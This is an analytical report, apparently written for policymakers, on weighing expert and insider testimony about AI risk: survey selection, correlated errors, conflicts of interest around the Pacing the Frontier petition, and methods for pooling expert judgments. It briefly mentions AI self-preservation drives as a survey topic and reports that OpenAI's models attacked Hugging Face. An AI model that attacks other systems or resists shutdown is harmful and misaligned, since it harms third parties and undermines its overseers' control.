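The main reason is probably that people seldom devote their careers to preventing extinction unless they think it is fairly likely. One critic objected that the summit's organisers had chosen guests partly because they agreed with a particular set of ideas, and an organiser accepted that this was fair to say of an event about existential risk. The guests still disagreed widely, with the middle half of their answers running from 14% to 50%.

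The 25% is therefore the opinion of a specialised community, and officials shouldn't treat it as a correction to the 5%. The choice of group matters most in a small panel. If six safety leaders each say 25% and six AI authors each say 5%, the panel's mean is 15%. Inviting two safety leaders and ten authors instead would almost halve the mean, to 8.3%.

### Does knowledge make people worry?

Safety leaders might reply that they worry more because they know more. Field's survey is the most direct evidence on this. He emailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. They rated how well they knew four ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the prediction that AI systems with very different goals will pursue some of the same subgoals, such as avoiding being switched off. 21% knew it well or fairly well, while 63%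 had never heard of it or had only heard the name.

The less familiar people were with this idea, the more they tended to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in their answers. The difference was larger for scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Of those who knew that subject, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the others.

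Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. But the same pattern would appear if people who were already worried were more likely to seek out safety research. People mostly learn phrases such as "instrumental convergence" by reading what the safety community writes, which makes this second explanation more likely. People can also accept the idea without knowing its name. Although 63% of respondents were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI.

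The seven or so safety researchers in the sample explain part of the pattern. Only about 20 to 25 respondents knew scalable oversight well, so the 15% is three or four people. Safety researchers' average answer to the question about turning off AI was so low that none of the seven can have agreed. If all seven knew scalable oversight well, leaving them out would raise the 15% to a little over 20%. That is still well below 41%, but with so few people left, the remaining difference could easily be due to chance.

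Field also ran an experiment that bears on the two explanations. He randomly assigned each participant one of four short texts to read. Three were warnings about advanced technology, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell on the difficulty of controlling AI, and the fourth was a magazine article that mentioned neither human-level AI nor existential risk. If knowledge causes worry, people who read the warnings should have become more worried than those who read the article. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not enough to show that the texts had any effect.

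This counts against the idea that a brief introduction to the arguments would convert most sceptics. It is weaker evidence about the effect of deeper knowledge, because the reading took under five minutes and only 87 people continued past it, or about 22 per text. A simple comparison between two groups of that size would reliably detect only a shift of about one point or more on the five-point scale. A better experiment would randomly offer some researchers a paid, several-week course, offer it to others a year later, and compare the two groups' estimates in between. The experiment should also include a course on the engineering of current systems, since the most worried people in Field's survey knew slightly less than others about ordinary machine learning. A sceptic could attribute their worry to that gap, just as Field links scepticism to unfamiliarity with safety research.

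Until someone runs such an experiment, officials have no good reason to dismiss the sceptics as uninformed or the safety specialists as self-selected. Officials can ask both groups to explain instrumental convergence and the best objection to it, which would test their understanding without assuming which conclusion is right.

### Shared error

People who have passed the same gates are likely to make some of the same mistakes, so their judgments lack the independence that Condorcet's theorem requires. Statisticians measure how far two people's errors go together with a correlation, *r*. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. Suppose *n* people estimate the same quantity, the typical size of their errors is the same, with variance *v*, and every pair has the same correlation. Then

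variance of the error in their average = *v* × (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*) ÷ *n*

If *m* people made independent errors, the variance would be *v* ÷ *m*. Setting the two expressions equal shows how many independent judgments the *n* correlated ones are worth:

*m* = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

For 1,134 people and a correlation of 0.3, this is 1,134 ÷ 340.9, or about 3.3.

| Correlation between errors | Worth of 12 judgments | Worth of 1,134 judgments |
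|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 1,134 |
| 0.01 | 10.8 | 92 |
| 0.05 | 7.7 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 5.7 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

A list of any length is equivalent to at most 1 ÷ *r* independent judgments. At a correlation of 0.3, going from 12 people to 1,134 adds only about half an independent judgment. A correlation of 0.01 would be hard to notice between any two people, but it still reduces the value of the 1,134-person list by more than nine-tenths.

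Nobody has measured the correlation among AI insiders, so 0.3 is only an example. Measuring it would require many forecasts by the same people on questions with known answers. Agreement alone isn't enough to establish it, since people may agree because they are all right. The formula also applies only to numerical estimates, and a signature on *Pacing the Frontier* doesn't provide one. The formula shows how little a long list of signatories might add to an estimate of risk, but each signatory still counts as one person who wants the government to act.

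The correlation is probably higher among colleagues than among people at rival companies, who see different models and work for different managers. Suppose it is 0.3 within a company and 0.1 between companies. Then 533 people at one company carry about as much information as 3.3 independent judgments, while 20 people, five from each of four companies, carry about as much as 5.4. An official with time for 20 interviews would learn more by spreading them across companies than by reading hundreds of similar opinions from one. Including people who declined a job at an AI company, or who left one quietly, would also help, because they did not go through all the same selection steps.

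## Conflicts of interest and how to adjust for them

An insider whose job has been verified and who isn't afraid to speak may still gain or lose from what officials do next. A conflict of interest is a stake, financial or other, that could bias a person's judgment or statements. Having one doesn't make someone wrong or dishonest. A safety researcher with $2 million in company shares may report every test accurately, but an official who knows about the shares has a good reason to ask for the test logs.

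### What insiders stand to gain or lose

| Stake | How it could encourage reassurance | How it could encourage warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | Public alarm or strict rules could lower their value | Talk of very powerful AI can attract investors, and rules can keep out rivals |
| Salary and promotion | Managers may punish criticism | Managers who warn in public may favour staff who agree with them |
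| Future career | Other AI companies may not hire a critic | Safety groups, publishers and journalists look for insiders with warnings |
| Loyalty | Criticism can hurt friends and colleagues | Staff may like to think of their company as the careful one among reckless rivals |
| Public commitment to a view | Someone who has called the danger hype for years may find it hard to back down | Someone who resigned in protest may find it hard to admit that the danger was small |

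Shares are the easiest stake to measure, but it is often unclear whether they bias testimony toward understating or overstating risk. If a warning leads to rules that cut the company's value by 5%, a researcher with $2 million in shares loses $100,000. If the rules hurt rivals more and the company's value rises by 5%, the researcher gains the same amount. The direction of the bias is clearer in drug research, because a company's shareholders almost always benefit from good news about its drug.

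Financial disclosure forms don't record loyalty or commitment to a view, and both can outlast a shareholding. For example, a former employee may still be defending a famous resignation letter years after selling their shares.

### Warnings against the speaker's interest

People seldom invent statements that harm themselves. US federal courts generally exclude second-hand statements, but if the speaker can't testify, they admit some that ran strongly against the speaker's own interest. They reason that a sensible person would have said such a thing only if they believed it.

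VandeHei and Allen (2026) apply similar reasoning to AI companies in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. They argue that most businesses have fought limits on competition, so when AI companies ask for limits, "maybe we should believe them."

How much a warning should change an official's estimate of a danger depends on how much more likely the speaker is to give it if the danger is real than if it isn't. Suppose an official starts with a 10% estimate of a serious danger, or odds of 1 to 9. An employee who would suffer for speaking out might warn 40% of the time if the danger were real and 5% of the time if it weren't. That employee's warning multiplies the odds by 40 ÷ 5, or 8, and raises the estimate to 47%. An employee whose company benefits from warnings might give one 60% of the time if the danger were real and 40% if it weren't. The same warning from this employee multiplies the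 odds by only 1.5 and raises the estimate to 14%.

Some insiders have taken a large financial risk. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign its non-disparagement agreement. Roose (2024), in *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance*, reported that he was prepared to lose shares worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. Kokotajlo could not have known that OpenAI would later drop these agreements, so his refusal is strong evidence that he believed what he said, though not that he was right.

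### Warnings that help the company

A company that says its next model may be too powerful to control is also telling investors that the model is very powerful. A reputation for caution also helps with recruitment. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice, and that customers and the media sometimes respond similarly. Amodei's point is that rivals then copy the practice. But if looking careful attracts staff and customers, a public warning doesn't necessarily hurt the company that gives it.

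Companies may also want rules that shut out competitors, which is a form of regulatory capture, where an industry bends regulation to its own benefit. Suppose audits and reports cost every developer $20 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, but half the revenue of one that earns $40 million. The Next Web noted that critics read every safety letter from the big companies as an attempt at regulatory capture, and called this "a charge, not a proven motive".

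A joint slowdown could save large AI companies money even if it didn't harm smaller rivals. Suppose two companies each spend $10 billion a year on training to keep up with each other. If both agree to halve that spending, they may keep the same customers and each save $5 billion a year. *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four consumers filed an antitrust complaint in San Francisco in September 2026 that described the push for pacing as an agreement between competitors to hold back product improvements. On the day of the filing, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, called the industry's change of mind responsible and not self-interested. Microsoft had not publicly accepted the proposal to coordinate and is not a defendant.

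Companies might even prefer formal rules to the restrictions they already faced, because a written procedure would make such decisions easier to plan for. Nolan reported that the US government had spent two months restricting new models with few rules and little transparency. Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of one.

The warnings may still be true, just as a smoke alarm salesman can be right about the danger of fire. But a commercial motive makes a warning weaker evidence, so officials have to look for other evidence of the danger.

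### How to tell the two explanations apart

Sincere worry and commercial strategy can produce the same speech, but they should lead to different behaviour when safety costs money. An official can look for several signs of sincerity:

- The speaker supports rules that cost their own company more than its smaller rivals.
- The speaker turns down legal protection that would benefit their company.
- The company accepts a cost before its rivals do, and outsiders can confirm it.
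- The speaker keeps the same position after the company's interests change.

A company's support for a joint slowdown is a poor test of its motives, because it could want one for safety or commercial reasons. In September 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That makes the plan easier for companies to accept, but it also makes their acceptance weak evidence of their motives.

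### The companies' part in *Pacing the Frontier*

*Pacing the Frontier* presents itself as a statement from employees, but OpenAI helped with the wording, which made it partly a company project. Axios quoted Altman as saying that pacing AI was "in everyone's interest", but he did not say which words OpenAI had influenced. An employee who knew that senior colleagues had worked on the text might have signed partly to please them.

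The companies' endorsements committed them to very little. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced both in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. OpenAI said the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future" and hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Anthropic supported the petition and said its research pointed to the need for such tools. Neither endorsement included a promise to slow down alone. That fits the petition's claim that competition makes slowing down alone too great a sacrifice, but it doesn't show whether the companies mean what they said.

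Mowshowitz quotes Andrew Trask's estimates, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, that 9.8% of employees signed at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. The rate was highest at Anthropic, the company whose chief executive had signed and whose reputation depends most on safety. Employees there may have felt encouraged to sign, or Anthropic may simply attract people who were already worried. An anonymous poll of staff at all three companies would help, because it would remove most of the reward for agreeing with the boss.

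Some later actions did involve a sacrifice. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI said it was deliberately slowing down because developing and testing more capable models had become riskier. Altman had already said that the Hugging Face break-in forced OpenAI to pause training. A company whose models have just attacked another firm has legal and security reasons to pause, so the pause is only moderate evidence of a wider concern about the speed of AI development.

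### Amodei's November proposals

On 30 November Amodei outlined a possible US law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators who work inside the companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and pacing of the most advanced models. The proposals would let the government block training or releases, and would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one.

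VandeHei and Allen reported that David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called this "regulatory capture". Sacks argued that big companies can absorb the fixed costs, especially if they sell a single family of models, but the many small companies that build custom models can't.

The charge depends heavily on which companies the law would cover. In October Sacks had criticised a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill would treat a model as "frontier" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The leading models take about 10²⁷, or 100 times as many (EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*). If training costs rise in proportion to calculations and a leading model costs $1 billion to train,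 the rules would cover models that cost more than $10 million. As computing gets cheaper, more start-ups would exceed the threshold.

A low threshold can have an honest purpose. Safety advocates have long warned about smaller models, especially those anyone can download and strip of safeguards. An official could ask Anthropic for test results showing which dangerous tasks a model just above the threshold can do. If the company couldn't produce any and still opposed a higher threshold, the charge of capture would look much stronger.

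Other parts of the proposals are harder to explain as capture. In September, Sacks accused the companies of wanting to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and of demanding an approval process that would supersede product liability (Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). But in November Amodei wrote that obeying AI laws should not protect companies from liability, and that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas (quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). A company that wanted only to protect itself would have good reason to seek the opposite on both points.

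Anthropic's record on state law also counts against the charge. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says the company supported several recent state laws that require developers to publish their safety practices. One of these, California's SB 53, places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it burdens Anthropic more than a start-up.

Amodei also says Anthropic has given up revenue for its mission and recently delayed the main training run for its next model by six weeks. Mowshowitz thinks the company sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced to act in ways outsiders can't see. The outside evaluators Anthropic has let work inside the company could check whether safety caused the delay. According to EconoTimes, the investment firm Wedbush did not expect the November essay to change Anthropic's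 revenue or computing costs much in the near term, so publishing it was not much of a sacrifice.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project makes nearly the opposite complaint to Sacks. Lifland thinks the plan is too weak, and would pause AI research and development as soon as possible while the US tries to negotiate an international deal. Both critics could be right, since a law could be expensive for start-ups and still do too little about the most dangerous systems. Amodei opposes a pause, which would cost Anthropic far more than the measures in the essay. A self-interested executive would oppose it too, but so would anyone who believed Amodei's stated reason, that a pause would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

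On this evidence, regulatory capture is a reasonable objection to the 10²⁵ threshold but a poor explanation of the proposals as a whole. The next test will come when Congress writes a bill. If Anthropic's lobbyists defend liability and state laws after other companies offer to trade them away, that will be stronger evidence against capture than an essay can provide.

### Meta's chief executive and chief scientist

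Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed *Pacing the Frontier* and wrote in an accompanying comment that AI would soon bring "unprecedented social and safety risks". Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who had complained about rivals' "doom" in July, rejected a coordinated slowdown in September. ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) reports his argument that each company already has the incentive to train its models safely, and faces "significant liability" if it doesn't.

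Zhao and Zuckerberg both work for Meta, so a shared interest in its success can't explain why they disagree. Zhao's signature on the statement is somewhat more informative than an Anthropic employee's, because signing at Anthropic meant agreeing with the chief executive. But his signing wasn't clearly an act of defiance, since he may have signed before Zuckerberg spoke, and the statement contained no request to Meta.

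Zuckerberg's position fits Meta's business. He wants companies to devote most of their computing power to "serving people" instead of racing to build AI that improves itself, and Meta sells services to billions of people. But he also said Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months to make it safe, and added, "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would." If that is accurate, the delay is a costly step like Anthropic's and deserves the same credit and scrutiny.

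### Critics and investors have interests too

Sacks co-founded Craft Ventures, which invests in start-ups, the companies he says the rules would hurt. He conceded that some of the draft bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", and this is his most informative remark because it doesn't help his case. Chipmakers benefit when more people train models, and the lawyers behind an antitrust suit can earn fees if it succeeds.

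Investors have an even larger stake. Axios reported that roughly 40% of the US stock market was tied to expectations about AI, and that a record one-third of the country's wealth depended on those shares. Many officials and their voters own some of these shares through pension funds, so the people who judge the testimony also have a conflict of interest.

People who warn about AI for a living also have conflicts of interest. A safety charity may raise more money when the danger seems greater, and an author with a book about extinction would find it awkward to become less worried. Evaluators need companies to keep giving them access, which may discourage harsh reports. Anthropic did not sign the open-weights letter and, as Willison noted, called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. A crackdown could reduce misuse and would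 also stop competitors from copying Anthropic's products cheaply.

Officials should require everyone who offers an opinion to answer the same questions about money, career and past public positions. Discounting only the companies' opinions would give more influence to people whose interests are less visible.

### How much sponsorship changes conclusions

Nobody has measured how much AI insiders' stakes bias their testimony, but medical researchers have studied a similar problem. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 75 papers for Cochrane, a network that combines medical evidence. Most of them compared drug or device studies sponsored by the manufacturer with studies funded in other ways. The sponsored studies reached favourable conclusions 34% more often (uncertainty range 19% to 51%). If 60 of every 100 independent studies favoured a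 treatment, about 80 of every 100 sponsored ones would.

The sponsored studies did no worse on standard quality checks, such as whether researchers had assigned patients to treatments properly, and they were better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment. But their conclusions matched their own results less often. Part of the difference could be innocent if companies tend to sponsor trials of their most promising drugs. However, a company can also compare its drug with a weak alternative or describe a modest result enthusiastically, and neither would make the trial look badly run.

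Officials can make similar checks on AI companies' safety reports. They can ask which tests the company considered but did not run, and have someone outside the company write a conclusion from the raw results before reading the company's own. The 34% figure does not carry over to AI, because it measures a bias towards a known product, while an AI company's interests could make its staff exaggerate a danger or play it down.

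### When disclosure makes advice worse

Requiring people to declare their interests, the obvious remedy, can backfire. In Cain, Loewenstein and Moore's *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), participants guessed the value of coins in several jars. They saw the jars only briefly and from a distance, so advisers who had examined the jars closely gave them suggestions. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others when it was high.

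| What the adviser was paid for | Did the guesser know? | Average suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate guess | Yes | $16.48 |
| A high guess | No | $20.16 |
| A high guess | Yes | $24.16 |

Disclosure made the biased advisers exaggerate by another $4. They may have expected guessers to discount the advice, or felt that an open warning made exaggeration fair. The guessers allowed for the conflict, but not by enough, and they did worse than when they weren't told about it.

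A game with coins differs greatly from testimony to a legislature, where a false statement can end a career. Disclosure can also improve behaviour if people can avoid the conflict. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, found that advisers who would have to disclose a conflict often chose to avoid it, so that they had nothing to disclose. An AI researcher who hopes to advise the government might sell shares or turn down a consulting contract for the same reason.

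How a conflict of interest is disclosed also matters. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that some people followed advice they distrusted because they didn't want to seem to accuse the adviser of bias. This pressure was weaker when a third party disclosed the conflict or when people could decide in private. A committee clerk could therefore send officials a list of each witness's interests before the hearing, and the officials could decide after the witnesses have left.

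### Rules that advisory panels use

| Remedy | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Members of the UN's AI panel must declare conflicts | Readers don't know how much to adjust |
| Recusal | Members of US drug committees sit out decisions that affect their finances | The panel may lose its best specialist |
| Exclusion | The EU's AI Act requires its scientific panel to be independent of AI providers | The panel loses people with direct knowledge |
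| Discounting | An analyst gives conflicted experts less weight | Nobody knows the right discount |
| Balance | The UN's AI panel has no more than two members from one employer | Members from rival companies can share an interest |

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts for advice on new drugs. Federal law bars members from matters that would affect their own finances or those of a spouse, minor child or employer. The agency can waive the ban if it needs someone's expertise enough, but must publish the waiver. Its 2008 guidance generally ruled out anyone whose conflicting interests exceeded $50,000.

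*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Drug Advisory Committee Meetings* (Lurie, Almeida and colleagues, 2006) examined 221 meetings held between 2001 and 2004, before those limits. At least one member or voting consultant declared a conflict at 73% of the meetings, but only 1% of members sat out. Removing the conflicted voters would usually have made the vote less favourable to the drug, but would not have reversed the majority at any meeting.

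The type of conflict may matter more than whether one exists. *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) examined votes by almost 1,400 committee members over 15 years. Members with financial ties only to the drug's maker had 1.49 times the odds of voting for the drug, which would raise a 50% chance to 60%. Those who sat on an advisory board for that company alone had about five times the odds, which would raise a 50% chance to 83%. Members with ties to several competing companies showed no such bias.

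A panel on AI risk could therefore prefer a consultant who has worked for four rival developers to one who depends on a single company. This would help most on questions where the companies' interests conflict, such as whose safety tests are better. It would help less on whether the industry needs stricter rules, where all four clients may want the same answer.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) distinguishes strong opinions from conflicts of interest. Its authors must declare professional and financial interests that could impair their objectivity or give someone an unfair advantage. A person with a conflict can take part only in exceptional cases, when their contribution is unique and the panel can manage the conflict and disclose it publicly. A strong view that brings no personal gain is not a conflict under these rules, and the panel deals with it by choosing authors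 who disagree. An AI panel that followed this rule would not exclude Lifland for favouring a pause or an academic for calling extinction a fantasy, but it would not let either of them write a chapter alone.

Discounting conflicted experts' estimates is the hardest remedy to apply, because an analyst must know both the direction and the size of the bias. A simpler approach is to calculate the result with and without those experts. Suppose six insiders put a risk at 12% on average and six outsiders put it at 4%, so the whole panel averages 8%. Including the insiders changes the decision to adopt a safeguard only if the safeguard becomes worthwhile at a risk between 4% and 8%. In that case, policymakers should find out what the insiders know that the outsiders don't.

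### What exclusion would cost

Excluding insiders removes their bias and their knowledge together. Suppose an official wants to know what score an unreleased model will get on a dangerous-capabilities test. An insider's estimates are 5 points too high on average and also vary by about 5 points at random. An outsider has no bias, but guesses with a random error of about 15 points. Statisticians combine the two kinds of error by adding their squares:

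- Insider: 5² + 5² = 50
- Outsider: 0² + 15² = 225

The biased insider is a much better source. Averaging nine outsiders' estimates would reduce their total to 225 ÷ 9, or 25, but only if their errors were independent, which is unlikely when they all lack the same internal results. An outsider could easily be the better source on a question where inside knowledge helps less and the insider's stake matters more, such as whether the company needs stricter regulation.

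Strict exclusion would also rule out many people besides current employees. Many academics receive grants or free computing from AI companies, and many former employees still own shares. A panel without these people might have to rely on documents the companies chose to publish, which would give the companies more influence over it.

Drug regulators avoid this problem by taking evidence from a drug's manufacturer without giving it a vote. The manufacturer must submit its trial data, and its scientists present the results and answer questions in public. In 2025 the FDA said it would also stop appointing industry employees as committee members wherever the law allowed, though they could still attend and speak. Similarly, the *International AI Safety Report* includes company staff among its reviewers but gives independent writers control of the text.

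For AI, governments would also need the power to demand the evidence. A drug company must hand over its trial results before it can sell a new medicine, whereas an AI company can usually decide which internal tests an outside panel sees. Until that changes, a panel that bars insiders from voting should still question them, under legal protection and with access to their test logs.

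## Which ways of combining judgments have proved most accurate

After deciding whose judgments to include, a panel must choose a rule for combining them. The longest-running dispute is over performance weighting, which gives more influence to experts who did well on calibration questions. Equal weighting requires no such test, so testing the experts is worthwhile only if it improves the pooled answers.

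### Performance weighting on held-out questions

If an analyst sets the weights and judges the result on the same questions, performance weighting will look better than it is. A fairer test sets the weights using some of the calibration questions and scores the pooled answers on the rest. Scoring the target questions would be better still, but Colson and Cooke point out that researchers consult experts because they can seldom observe those answers.

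The decision analyst Robert Clemen ran the first such test on 14 studies that had used Cooke's method. He removed one question at a time, recalculated the weights and predicted the missing answer. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 9 of the 14 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that favourable would occur about 21% of the time, so the difference was not statistically significant. Lin and Cheng extended the test to 28 studies and found a significant advantage for performance weighting, but they found no significant advantage when they extended it to 40.

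Cooke objects that testing by removing one question at a time is biased against performance weighting. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another gives it 20%, and ten tosses produce five of each. The experts have done equally well and get equal weight, so the pooled forecast is 50%. If the analyst removes one of the tails, the remaining tosses favour the first expert, who gets four times the weight of the second. The pooled chance of tails then drops to 32%, even though the toss to be predicted is a tail. Removing a head causes the opposite mistake. A new toss would not systematically go against the earlier ones in this way.

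Later tests held out several questions at a time. Cooke divided the questions in 13 large studies in half and used each half to predict the other. Eggstaff and colleagues tried every possible division of the questions in 62 studies. Colson and Cooke then applied Eggstaff's code to 33 newer studies, using 80% of the questions to set the weights. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) expanded that set to 49 studies in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*.

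| Test | Questions held out | Result for performance weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Clemen | One at a time | Ahead in 9 of 14 studies |
| Lin and Cheng, 28 studies | One at a time | Significantly ahead |
| Lin and Cheng, 40 studies | One at a time | No significant difference |
| Cooke | Half | Ahead in 20 of 26 comparisons |
| Eggstaff and colleagues | Every possible division | Significantly ahead |
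| Colson and Cooke | About 20% | Ahead in 26 of 33 studies |
| Cooke and colleagues | About 20% | Ahead in 42 of 49 studies |

If the methods were equally good, performance weighting would win at least 26 of 33 studies about once in a thousand attempts, and at least 42 of 49 less than once in five million. The 49 studies include the 33, so the last two rows are not separate confirmations. But if the results of the original 33 did not change, performance weighting won all 16 added studies.

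### Narrower ranges at some cost in accuracy

"Ahead" in the last two rows means a higher product of statistical accuracy and information, which is also how the experts' weights are set. On held-out questions in the 49 studies, equal weighting had the better average accuracy score, 0.54 against 0.43, but performance weighting came out ahead because it was more informative. Colson and Cooke found that performance weighting had about double the information score of equal weighting, which corresponds roughly to ranges half as wide.

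These figures imply an overall advantage of about 1.6 (0.43 ÷ 0.54 × 2), close to the typical ratio of 1.63 that Cooke and colleagues report. The ratio was 3.4 when Colson and Cooke scored 33 studies on the same questions that had set the weights. Much, but not all, of the apparent advantage therefore disappears on new questions.

Whether a narrower range is worth being wrong slightly more often depends on the decision. Suppose performance weighting puts next year's losses from AI-enabled fraud between $2 billion and $6 billion, while equal weighting puts them between $1 billion and $9 billion. A police force planning its staffing might prefer the narrower range. A regulator that must make sure banks survive a very bad year has more reason to prefer the wider one.

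Equal weighting is also more reliable than its losing record suggests. On all the calibration questions, it scored below 0.05 for accuracy in only one of Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, on invasive species in the Great Lakes, while the best individual expert did so in seven. Averaging people's full probability distributions usually corrects much of their overconfidence, even when the analyst doesn't know who is most accurate.

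### Why one very good expert matters so much

Performance weighting helps most when at least one expert is both accurate and precise. Cooke and colleagues found that its typical advantage over equal weighting on held-out questions was 2.1 when the best expert's accuracy score was above 0.5, and 1.2 otherwise. The number of experts and the number of calibration questions had less effect.

In two of the studies that Colson and Cooke analysed, performance weighting gave all the weight to one person. The scores for these studies come from the same questions that set the weights.

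| Study | Weighting | Accuracy | Information | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco, seven experts | Equal | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| Tobacco, seven experts | Performance | 0.69 | 1.06 | 0.73 |
| Nebraska, four experts | Equal | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Nebraska, four experts | Performance | 0.03 | 1.45 | 0.05 |

The top tobacco expert was well calibrated and gave narrow ranges, so including the other six would have added mostly noise. Nobody on the Nebraska panel combined the two. Its highest scorer gave narrow ranges but was overconfident, and including the other three widened the pooled ranges enough to capture more of the true answers.

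A third study, labelled San Diego, shows the risk of skipping the held-out test. On the questions used to set the weights, performance weighting scored 0.61 and equal weighting scored 0.36. But performance weighting did worse than equal weighting on held-out questions, no matter how many questions the analysts used to set the weights.

Weighting experts can improve a forecast only if they differ in skill rather than luck. Cooke and colleagues tested this by randomly shuffling each panel's answers among its members. If luck explained the differences, the best expert in a shuffled panel would score about as well as the best real one. Experts' scores differed far more in the real panels than in the shuffled ones, a result chance would produce less than about once in a million attempts. So some experts were better than their colleagues, at least on similar questions in the same session. The test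 cannot show whether they would also be better at a different kind of question.

### What the critics dispute

In *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, Bolger and Rowe (2015) argue that unequal weights are unlikely to bring significant benefits because a reliable and valid measure of expertise is so difficult to build. Part of the problem is that panels answer few calibration questions, between 7 and 17 each in Colson and Cooke's 33 studies. With ten questions, the 80% rule leaves two for the test. An analyst can average the results over all 45 possible pairs, but the 45 tests reuse the same ten answers.

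Critics can also reasonably question the choice to multiply accuracy by information in the score, since someone who cared only about accuracy would have preferred equal weighting on average. Eggstaff and colleagues partly answered this criticism by also measuring how close the central estimates came to the truth, which the weights do not directly reward. The performance-weighted estimate was closer in 74% of 75 million held-out predictions. These predictions come from dividing the same 62 studies in many ways, so they are far from independent, but the percentage still favours performance weighting.

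Most of the favourable evidence comes from the method's developers and their collaborators, and Cooke co-wrote both of the largest recent comparisons. He and Colson object that Lin and Cheng did not report checking their code against the standard software, and that some of their figures differ greatly from published ones. Eggstaff's code also had errors that affected a few cases, which researchers corrected after publication. Cooke and colleagues have put the expert data online, so sceptics can rerun the analysis with different code and a different score.

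Hemming and colleagues (2020) tried performance weights in an ecological case study, *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments*. Their experts had discussed and revised their answers under the IDEA protocol. The weights could improve the pooled judgments, but Hemming and colleagues concluded that nobody can guarantee an improvement in advance, and that decision-makers must judge whether the possible improvement justifies the time. Even this test was not wholly independent, because Anca Hanea, one of the team, also works on Cooke's method.

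The critics have shown that a typical gain from performance weighting across a database of studies is weak grounds for expecting a gain in a particular panel, especially one with few questions and no outstanding expert. They have not shown that performance weighting does harm on average.

### Best guesses, full ranges and medians

Officials often want a single number and ask each expert only for a best guess. Cooke and colleagues compared three ways of producing one on 570 questions. The simplest was to average the experts' 50th percentiles, treated as best guesses. The other two pooled the experts' full distributions, one with equal weights and the other with weights based on performance, and took the median of the result.

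| Method | Typical error, relative to averaging best guesses |
|---|---|
| Average of best guesses | 100% |
| Median of equally weighted distributions | 68% |
| Median of performance-weighted distributions | 61% |

Cooke and colleagues report improvements of 46% and 65% because the averaged best guesses missed by 1.46 and 1.65 times as much as the two other methods. Compared with averaging best guesses, asking for ranges and pooling them properly reduced error by 32%, and adding performance weights brought the reduction to 39%. Most of the gain therefore comes from the ranges and the pooling. Performance weights cut the remaining error by only about 12%, and even that may overstate their benefit, because the comparison apparently used the same questions to set the weights and to measure the errors.

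An average of best guesses can be far off. In a study for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The answer was 200. The average best guess was 533, while the medians of both pooled distributions were close to 200. A few very high guesses can easily pull up a mean. An official who has only best guesses can take their median instead, which may give part of the same gain in accuracy with no extra effort.

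Another mistake is to average the ends of people's ranges. If one expert's 90% range runs from 0 to 1 and another's from 10 to 11, averaging the ends gives 5 to 6, a narrow range that both experts consider very unlikely to contain the answer. Averaging the probabilities gives a distribution spread between 0 and 11, which reflects the disagreement. Colson and Cooke report that averaging the ends failed the accuracy test at the 5% level in 18 of 33 studies.

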